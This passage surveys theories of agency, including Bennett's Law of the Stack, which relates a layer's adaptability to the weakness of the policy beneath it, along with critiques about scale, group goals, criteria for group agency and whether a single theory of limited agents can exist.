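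Bennett describes a system as a stack of layers, such as cells, organs and an organism. At each layer a policy rules some things out and leaves others open, and its "weakness" is the number of ways of filling in the details that it still allows. The central theorem, the Law of the Stack, limits how adaptable one layer can be by the weakness of the policy beneath it:

utility above + number of correct outputs above ≤ 2^(weakness below)

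Utility here means how much room the best correct policy leaves beyond what the task requires. The proof works by counting. Each possibility that the lower layer leaves open supplies at most one term for the layer above, and k terms can form at most 2^k combinations. If a crew's standing orders leave three possibilities open, the layer above has at most 8 combinations, while five open possibilities would allow at most 32. The theorem sets only an upper limit, so a company that gives its crews more freedom may still adapt badly.

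Too much control can also break up a group. Suppose a company's northern branch can work with plan A or plan B, and its southern branch with plan B or plan C, so both can follow plan B. If head office bans plan B in the north, each branch still has a plan it can follow, but they no longer have one in common. Bennett compares this, purely as an analogy, to cancer, in which cells cut off from the rest of the body pursue their own goals.

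Counting open possibilities also reveals an effect that a single utility total missed when the shipping firm took route planning away from its captains. Armies that practise "mission command" do the opposite, stating the aim and letting the unit on the spot depart from detailed orders. Bennett offers such cases as illustrations, not evidence. The theory uses the same kind of object at every layer, but it defines goals only as sets of correct outputs and doesn't measure how much anyone wants them. It allows the members of a group to have incompatible plans, but it doesn't model bargaining or bluffing.

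### What changes with scale

A theory that applies unchanged at every level may miss things that differ between levels. Another critic of Ngo suggests that competition determines how far ahead an agent plans. A firm can make ten-year investments if no rival could bankrupt it within ten years. Selection on whole groups, as in ant colonies, favours cooperation among their members. The amount of computation required also limits planning. But the critic doubts that selection and limits on computation can explain how millions of people build a country that then tries to settle the moon. An explanation would also need to cover how people extend their values to strangers.

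*Notes on Compositional Agency*, a set of unsigned online notes, conjectures that groups of more than about a thousand people communicate too poorly to share complicated values. Such groups fall back on the simplest aim everyone can recognise, keeping the group in existence. The notes mention communist states that turned to nationalism, and contrast them with Kongō Gumi, a Japanese builder that lasted well over a thousand years, mostly as a small family business. A few chosen cases can't establish a threshold, and many large organisations pursue other aims. But if the conjecture is even partly right, a modeller can't get a state's goals by pooling its citizens' goals, as they could for a committee of five.

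*A Matter of Time* (2026) sets a stricter test for group agency. The group has to renew the constraints that hold it together, have its own standard for what counts as staying viable, and sense and control things in ways that its members' agency doesn't fully explain. Memory, planning and coordination aren't enough. A firm that trains its own staff and rewrites its own rules might pass, but a project team that disbands when the project is delivered probably wouldn't.

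There may be no single theory of agency. The post *We are confused about agency* compares agency to life, which has some general principles, such as evolution, but works through many different mechanisms. Its author thinks expected utility suits ideal agents quite well and sees no reason to expect an equally elegant theory of limited ones. Ngo replies that the flaws in expected utility theory are clues to a better one, as anomalies in physics were before Einstein. Another reader adds that a good theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of ideal agents as the limits disappear. The author accepts this, but points out that it is only a condition such a theory would have to meet if it existed.
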